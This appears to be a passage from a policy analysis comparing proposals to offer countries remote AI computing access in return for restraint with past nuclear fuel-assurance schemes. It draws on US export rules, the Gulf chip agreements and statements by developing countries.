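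*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) considers the buyers' position and advises dependent states to negotiate "standing assurances" of continued access to leading models, alone or in groups. It cites the exemptions improvised for trusted partners in June 2026 as evidence that access depends on diplomacy. It also advises organisations to use at least two independent suppliers and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. Of these proposals, it is the closest to a fuel assurance in the strict sense, because it deals with a supplier that stops supplying, and it asks for no restraint in return.

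| Proposal | What the state would get | What it would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | AI infrastructure for permitted uses | Training above 10^24 FLOP, some research, large unmonitored clusters |
| Belfield | The right to import advanced chips | Unsupervised advanced AI development |
| O'Keefe | A choice of benefits, including inference capacity | Freedom from common safety rules |
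| Gomes | Chips and shared computing under regional oversight | Secrecy about large training runs |
| CNAS | AI applications | Nothing formally |
| "GAVI for AI" | Wider access to computing | Nothing |
| *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* | Time on public machines | Nothing |
| *Sovereign by necessity?* | Assured access to leading models | Nothing |

Governments have offered other countries help with AI without requiring them to forgo AI facilities in return. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 promised to help poorer countries with AI infrastructure and services. The American-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI announced $100 million in 2024 for training and wider access. Dennis and colleagues, who describe both, see them partly as ways of winning diplomatic support.

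### American export controls

Computing access already comes with conditions, mostly through American export law. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended these controls to the whole world. Under its tiers, close allies could buy freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and the rest, including Brazil, Argentina, Egypt and South Africa, faced a national ceiling of roughly 50,000 H100 chips over three years unless an approved operator ran the data centre.

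This was the closest any government has come to limiting other countries' computing capacity. But it limited chips without the importing states' agreement and offered them no computing abroad in return. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A Carnegie Endowment commentary (2025) argued for keeping some version of the tiers, with better terms for partners such as India, and for using chips "as leverage" in deals with undecided states.

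A new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule and, for the first time, directly targeted large-scale remote access by Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, already required a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, as guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed in May, but those companies could still rent chips that someone else owned. In announcing the new rule, BIS (2026) said it wanted to keep companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

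According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. This measure combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic.

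The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among several sites. It also applies if an operator starts serving such customers after the chips have arrived. Operators that already provided this much computing power have 90 days from the effective date to get a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions".

The rule shows that a government can control remote access by controlling the chips behind it, even in another country's data centres. Unlike the offer, the rule depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a Chinese company cannot regain access by promising to train only small models. Belfield had argued that his agreement would be better for China than the existing controls, since it would at least give China a way to qualify.

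The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It also restores licensing for groups of countries that include Egypt and the Gulf states. For the five newly added countries, it exempts qualifying American companies and their subsidiaries, as long as the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo more easily than a Brazilian one can. Brazil has not agreed to give up anything, but the exemption makes renting computing power from an American company easier than buying the chips.

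Washington has also relaxed some controls. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) changed the policy on certain chip exports to China from presuming refusal to judging them case by case. The chips include Nvidia's H200, a close relative of the H100. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include enough supply for American buyers, independent testing in the United States, and checks on customers and remote users. These checks resemble the fourth step of the offer, though the buyer keeps the chips.

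### The Gulf agreements

The United States has made its most prominent chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In May 2025 it agreed with the Emirates on a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, where American companies would run much of the computing. The Emirates promised to bring its security rules closer to American ones, to prevent the diversion of chips, and to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the Emirates. That November the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

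These terms cover who may use the chips and how well the owners protect them. CNAS wanted them also to prevent either country from overtaking the United States in computing power, which would have been a cap, though a very high one. Other countries in the region have moved closer to Washington too. Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) reports that Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework on AI within 48 hours of each other in January 2026.

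The United Arab Emirates is the most instructive case because it gave up enrichment in return for American nuclear cooperation but made no similar promise in the AI agreement. It gained large computing facilities on its own territory and paid for them partly by investing in the United States. A government seeking restraint from other countries would have to explain why they should accept remote access when the Emirates had obtained the machines.

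## Which objections would carry over to computing access

Most of the objections to fuel assurances would also apply to an offer of remote computing in return for restraint, some more strongly and others less so. No government has had to respond to such an offer, so any forecast has to rely on what states said about fuel and on what they now say and buy in AI.

| Objection to the fuel schemes | Strength against a computing offer | Main reason |
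|---|---|---|
| Loss of a right | Weaker in law, similar in politics | No treaty protects computing capacity, but governments already claim a right to it |
| Unreliable trigger | Stronger | A service can stop at once, and nobody can store it |
| Political eligibility | Stronger | Present tests depend on nationality more than conduct |
| Missing complementary goods | Similar | Remote access saves a country electricity but not networks or skills |
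| Supplier cartel | Weaker for now | The two main suppliers, the United States and China, are rivals |
| Donor control | Stronger | Chips go out of date, so donors have to keep paying |
| Suppliers seeing customers' work | New | A cloud provider can learn far more about its customers than a uranium seller |

### A right without a treaty

Argentina argued in 2005 that states could enrich uranium before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed and that only an express agreement could take that freedom away. The argument is even simpler for computing, because no treaty limits how many chips a country may own or what it may train on them. A government is free to build what it likes until it agrees otherwise. But other governments have no duty to help it, and a state refused chips can cite nothing like Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promises the "fullest possible exchange" of nuclear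 technology.

The lack of a treaty also leaves suppliers of computing access with fewer arguments against national AI training. Nuclear customers had already promised not to make weapons, so their suppliers could ask whether an enrichment plant was consistent with that promise. Governments have made no comparable promise about AI, so a supplier would first have to convince them that national AI training was dangerous. Some are unconvinced. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia".

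Governments have begun to claim a right to AI. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, India, Egypt, South Africa and China, declared that all countries "have the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". "Develop" plainly covers training a model, whereas Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects the "production" of nuclear energy without mentioning enrichment. The leaders confined their statement to non-military AI, much as Article IV covers only peaceful uses.

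India went further in September 2026, when its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including by developing its own models (Jahangir and Hendrix 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Neither statement is binding. But like the objections to the fuel banks, they would let these governments show that they had never consented to a norm against national training if one began to form.

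### A service that can stop at once

Critics of the fuel banks feared a long argument over why a delivery had stopped. Computing users could not wait for such an argument to end, because they would notice a cut-off within minutes.

Something close to this happened on Friday 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States". The Business Times reported in *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (2026) that Anthropic believed the government had acted after learning that users could get around Fable 5's safety limits. Day (2026) reported in *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI* that Anthropic said it would disable both models for all its customers.

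Some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept a preview version of Mythos after the US order, but ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost its access (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Two weeks after the order, Washington let Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms (Reuters, in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks*). More than 100 companies and institutions regained access to Mythos 5 this way (The Business Times, 2026, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations*).

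The order covered finished models, so a customer renting only chips would have kept access to the chips. But the American rule of November 2026 on data centres that serve Chinese companies shows that Washington can restrict rented chips too.

A computing assurance copied from the fuel schemes would not have helped ENISA. The six-country concept did not cover supplies stopped over proliferation concerns. The equivalent rule for AI would exclude stoppages on security grounds, which apparently include ENISA's, even though nobody had accused it of anything. To be useful, the assurance would have to cover any customer that was not at fault.

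It would also need spare machines. Suppose a country relies on continuous use of 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips abroad. A second set, kept idle under another government's jurisdiction, would cost about $31 million, or nearly $8 million a year if the chips stay useful for four years. The reactor owner's spare reload costs a little over $3 million a year, and its uranium does not go out of date. Several countries could share the idle chips to spread the cost, but the June order hit every foreign customer at once, so a shared reserve would have been far too small.

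A country cannot store computing time, but it can store a model trained with it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that the release of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has no obvious nuclear parallel. A country that trains a model on rented chips, or downloads an open-weight one, can keep it after losing access to rented chips, though it still needs some chips at home to run it. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities, might produce 20,000 tokens (fragments of words) a second from a mid-sized model, or about 1.7 billion a day. That would serve some 86,000 civil servants who each used 20,000 tokens a day, but only about 1,700 if each ran AI agents that used a million. A stored model would therefore be a good emergency reserve for a few ministries but not for a whole economy.

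### Who qualifies

The G-77 thought it unfair that the fuel banks' eligibility rules could shut out a state whose safeguards case was still open. Those rules at least depended on the state's conduct. The June order excluded people by nationality, and the November rule excludes companies by the location of their headquarters, so neither group can regain access by changing its conduct.

An international offer could use better eligibility tests, but it would have to apply them constantly. The IAEA checks a customer's record before it releases uranium, and the customer then has the fuel. A computing provider could end access at any time during the contract, so even a brief dispute over eligibility would interrupt service to hospitals and ministries. The fairest approach would be to continue service until an independent body had found a breach. Gomes's proposed penalties are similar in that a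 first breach would lead to closer monitoring before any loss of access.

Private companies would probably make many of the decisions about access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers check customers' identities, as banks do, and refuse large amounts of computing to anyone unverified. A compliance department in Seattle might then delay the work of a ministry in Cairo, which would have no Director General to appeal to. The rule in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, which would favour projects that serve the public interest, would not depend on whether a government is trusted, but someone abroad would still decide which of that government's projects deserved help.

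### Networks, electricity and skills

The G-77 complained that the fuel banks offered neither finished fuel assemblies nor natural uranium. A computing quota would also be incomplete. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) names electricity, cooling, water and network connections as the real barriers to running AI in many regions, regardless of what software they have.

Remote access removes some of those barriers because the host country supplies the power and water, whereas the fuel banks left the hardest steps to the customer. But it also makes users more dependent on the network connection. In March 2024, damage to undersea cables off Côte d'Ivoire disrupted the internet in about a dozen African countries. A government there whose computing was all in Europe would have lost access to much of it that day, while a cluster at home would have kept working.

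The G-77 has asked for help with training, research institutes, local-language data and regulators, as well as computing. A sponsor whose main aim was restraint would have little reason to pay for these, because a country with trained engineers and good data is more likely to want its own machines. The fuel banks' sponsors likewise had little reason to stock natural uranium.

### Rival suppliers and continuing donations

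Ownership is about as concentrated in AI as it was in enrichment, where four companies held 97% of the market. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), two coalitions of civil society groups told the UN's AI meeting in July 2026 that American and Chinese companies control more than 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity, and called the result "neocolonial".

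The enrichment sellers agreed on the main question, that others should not enrich, but the United States and China are competing for influence, so a country that dislikes one supplier's terms can try the other. Pakistan is already doing this. In a Security Council speech, its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised China's plan for a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, of which Pakistan is a founding member (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026).

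The same rivalry would defeat an offer that asked for restraint, since a country could refuse the American conditions and rent from a Chinese company. The offer would work only if both governments imposed the same conditions, as Scher and colleagues propose. Customers would then face a true cartel, with no outside supplier. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that schemes built on a club of advanced states risk dividing the world further, a criticism also made of the nuclear regime.

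Donors would have more control over a computing fund than they had over the fuel bank, because the fund would need refilling every few years and they could reconsider each time. The IAEA expected their $150 million for the bank to last until 2036. The same sum would buy about 4,800 H100s at $31,000 each, but the chips would become outdated. Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2019, when the bank took its first delivery, does about an eighth as many calculations a second as an H100, while the uranium delivered that year is just as useful now.

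The G-77 wants funding to be "adequate, predictable and accessible", but it has also welcomed the UN Secretary-General's work on voluntary financing, which donors can withdraw. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a related open question: what recourse would others have if the party controlling AI development broke its agreements? The IAEA owns uranium stored in Kazakhstan. An equivalent for computing would need machines owned by an international body, in a country that none of the large suppliers could easily pressure.

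### Providers that can see the work

A cloud provider may be able to see its customers' data and programs, whereas a uranium seller knows how much fuel a reactor takes but not what its electricity powers. This could be the most serious new objection, because governments would be processing tax records, medical files and perhaps military plans on machines that a foreign company runs.

Cloud companies sell "confidential" machines that are meant to hide the customer's work even from the provider. *SoK* (2025), a security review of these services, found that the public cloud versions do not achieve this, partly because the provider still controls some of the low-level software. It adds that the American CLOUD Act can compel companies to disclose data they store anywhere in the world.

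The more closely a provider inspects a customer's work, the better it can verify that the customer is keeping its promises, but the more it also learns about the customer. Technology may reduce this conflict. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a customer could prove that it had avoided a particular dataset, or had run a safety test, without handing over its code. Brazil and the IAEA reached a similar compromise over the centrifuges at Resende.

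Law can also help a state keep data abroad without giving foreigners access to it. In 2017 Estonia arranged to keep copies of its government databases in a data centre in Luxembourg, which agreed to treat the site much like an embassy. Estonia controls the machines there. A state renting chips from a commercial cloud has no such protection.

Hosting the machines at home is only a partial remedy if a foreign company owns them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, warns that a government may claim jurisdiction over a data centre without controlling it. Control also depends on whether the government can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates.

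### What developing countries say

The G-77 now uses almost the same language about AI that was used in the fuel debates. In its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), given in New York in May, Uruguay's delegation said that developing countries "must not remain mere consumers" of AI. It called for "equitable, affordable and non-discriminatory" access to data, computing and models, and said that measures restricting technology flows needed careful examination. In July the G-77 told the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, that the next divide would be over "the capacity to shape technology". It also asked for respect for each country's "policy space", which in the nuclear debates meant freedom to choose a national fuel cycle.

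Unconditional remote access would meet the first of these demands but leave the second unresolved. Requiring renunciation would directly contradict the second.

Pakistan, which voted against the Russian fuel reserve in 2009, came closest to restating the old objection. Dar took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI, but said that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping". He argued that a safety agenda could become a strategy of exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back. Dar was speaking about slowing development in general, but his argument would be stronger against an offer that let suppliers keep training while asking everyone else to stop.

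South Africa now applies to AI the economic argument it made against the Global Nuclear Energy Partnership. Its foreign minister, Lamola, told the General Assembly that Africa must have a stake in shaping AI rules, and linked this to processing more of its critical minerals at home. The Democratic Republic of Congo, which mines much of the world's cobalt, made the same link. Its foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Congo has no realistic prospect of training a leading model, but Egypt also had no enrichment plant when it objected to nuclear fuel assurances.

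Argentina would probably still object to an international cap, but now because it is a regulation rather than because it divides rich countries from poor ones. President Javier Milei told the General Assembly that letting governments control AI innovation gives some people power to limit what everyone else can create.

These speeches are weak evidence of how governments would respond to a particular offer. The Non-Aligned Movement criticised the IAEA's fuel bank on the same day that two-thirds of the movement's members on the Board voted for the bank. Group statements also tend to reflect the views of the most committed members, and several of the most vocal had their own motives.

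### What they are building

Spending is better evidence, and it shows that some of these governments want their own machines. India's government approved an AI programme worth about $1.2 billion in 2024, and by 2025 it had a pool of about 38,000 AI chips. Private companies run the chips in India, and researchers and start-ups rent remote access to them at a subsidised price of less than a dollar an hour. After the June order, Indian technology leaders called the episode a wake-up call, according to *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (The Hindu BusinessLine, 2026). *National Security vs AI Access* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that the French president said India and France were exploring closer cooperation on AI.

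Brazil's national AI plan of 2024 set aside about 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion) over four years and aimed for one of the world's five most powerful supercomputers. Egypt's AI strategy for 2025 to 2030 lists infrastructure as one of its six pillars. The African Union adopted a continental strategy in 2024, and a summit in Kigali the next year proposed a $60 billion African AI fund, most of which donors and investors had yet to provide. In South Africa the initiative has come from a private company, Cassava Technologies, which announced in 2025 that it would install 3,000 Nvidia chips there and later expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria.

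All of these plans depend on imported chips, so none would make its owner as independent as Brazil is at Resende, where it builds its own centrifuges. They would still protect against a cut-off like the one in June, because a government can block new deliveries far more easily than it can switch off machines already installed in São Paulo.

### Governments that already accept dependence

Many governments accept foreign control when they are not asked to renounce anything. The United Arab Emirates let American companies run much of the computing at its new campus. In September 2025 Brazil offered tax breaks to data-centre owners, including foreign ones, if they reserved a tenth of their capacity for the domestic market. The next month OpenAI and an energy company, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre in Patagonia, with Milei's support. Estonia arranged for secondary-school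 pupils to use a version of ChatGPT, and Rwanda arranged for teachers to use a learning assistant built on Anthropic's Claude.

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes sovereignty over AI as a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. Most governments are in between. They resemble the states that bought enriched uranium on the open market for decades while defending the right to make their own.

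### Why resistance might be weaker

The nuclear precedent may well exaggerate how strongly states will object to arrangements for computing access. Opponents of the fuel banks had a treaty to defend and, as Algeria's delegate put it, had already made an "enormous concession" by giving up nuclear weapons. No state has conceded anything on AI. The leading opponents also still remembered broken American supply promises, and had spent decades on nuclear programmes that employed scientists, officials and officers. Equivalent computing programmes are a few years old.

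Most countries will never train a leading model, so they would give up nothing by promising not to. Some might welcome such a promise if their neighbours made it too. Respondents to the UNIDIR survey seemed to feel this way about enrichment, since they preferred guarantees for states that gave it up. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) argues that if the United States and China adopted a similar agreement and tied trade to it, other states would have a strong incentive to sign.

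China's position also helps this case. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, promotes AI capacity-building through a "Group of Friends" at the UN (Fu (2026), in *Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*). Governments can use Chinese cloud companies and freely downloadable Chinese models, so they have less reason to treat an American offer as a threat. Both powers have also endorsed wider sharing in general terms. In February 2026, 88 countries, including the United States and China, adopted the New Delhi declaration (Bhavsar (2026), in *AI Impact Summit 2026*), and one of its seven themes was the democratisation of AI resources.

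Cheap access might then discourage states from building their own clusters, as low enrichment prices after 2011 discouraged most newcomers from building enrichment plants. But the economic case for relying on outside suppliers is weaker for computing. Renting 1,000 H100s continuously for a year costs about $17.5 million at $2 per chip-hour, a typical price in 2025. Buying them costs $31 million, so a government with steady work for the chips would recover the price in about two years, even after paying for electricity and staff. A small cluster makes commercial sense for a large university, whereas a national enrichment plant makes none for a country with two reactors.

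That difference matters more than the absence of a treaty. Giving up enrichment affected the few countries that had or wanted plants, whereas a strict limit on chips would affect thousands of institutions in nearly every country. How many governments objected would depend largely on where the limit was set.

| Limit on national capacity | Cost of the chips | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, as in Scher and colleagues' draft for unmonitored sites | $0.5 million | Universities, hospitals and companies almost everywhere |
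| About 760 H100s, the threshold in the American rule of November 2026 | $24 million | Countries with several large projects, such as India and Brazil |
| 50,000 H100s, the Diffusion Rule's three-year ceiling | $1.6 billion | The Gulf states and, before long, India |

A Brazilian or Mexican national language model, at about 250 H100s, would exceed the first limit but fit easily under the second.

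### Terms likely to meet refusal or acceptance

The forecasts below are inferences from the fuel debates and from how governments have behaved on AI. Each could prove wrong, and the last column gives the evidence that would count against it.

| Term of the offer | Likely response | Evidence against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap or free access with nothing asked in return | Wide acceptance, along with requests for money, training and technology | Several G-77 members turn the access down, or the group condemns it as a substitute for local capacity |
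| A low limit on national training that binds only the recipients | Refusal by India, Brazil, South Africa and Egypt, and a formal G-77 objection | One of the four accepts without getting chips or an exemption in return |
| A limit on only the largest training runs, binding the United States and China too | Acceptance by most states, if they have a say in running it | The G-77 opposes it even with equal terms and a vote |
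| The supplier may suspend access on its own judgement | Acceptance by small states, refusal by large ones for essential services | India or Brazil moves essential services to a single foreign provider on these terms |
| The provider may read code and data to check compliance | Refusal for government work, acceptance by some companies and universities | Several governments agree to it for health or tax records |
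| Chips on national soil in return for security rules | Acceptance, as in the Gulf | Governments offered such terms reject them as interference |

The second forecast is the most likely to hold. Brazil, Egypt and South Africa voted against a Russian fuel reserve that required much less, and India, which abstained, now claims a right to develop its own models. All four would probably object even if only other countries had to sign, for fear that the limit would later be extended to them. A small state with a powerful ally might still accept such a limit, as the Emirates accepted a ban on enrichment in 2009, but one or two such cases would not refute the forecast.

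The third forecast is the least certain, because the critics of the fuel banks never had to decide whether they would accept equal treatment. At the General Assembly in 2026, some governments, including South Africa and Barbados, asked for a part in writing the rules on AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted rules that "every State has had the opportunity to shape". But India defended each nation's right to its own models without mentioning any limit. If Washington and Beijing did agree on a limit, India's reply would be the best early test. India might ask for a seat on the body in charge or stay out, as it did with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
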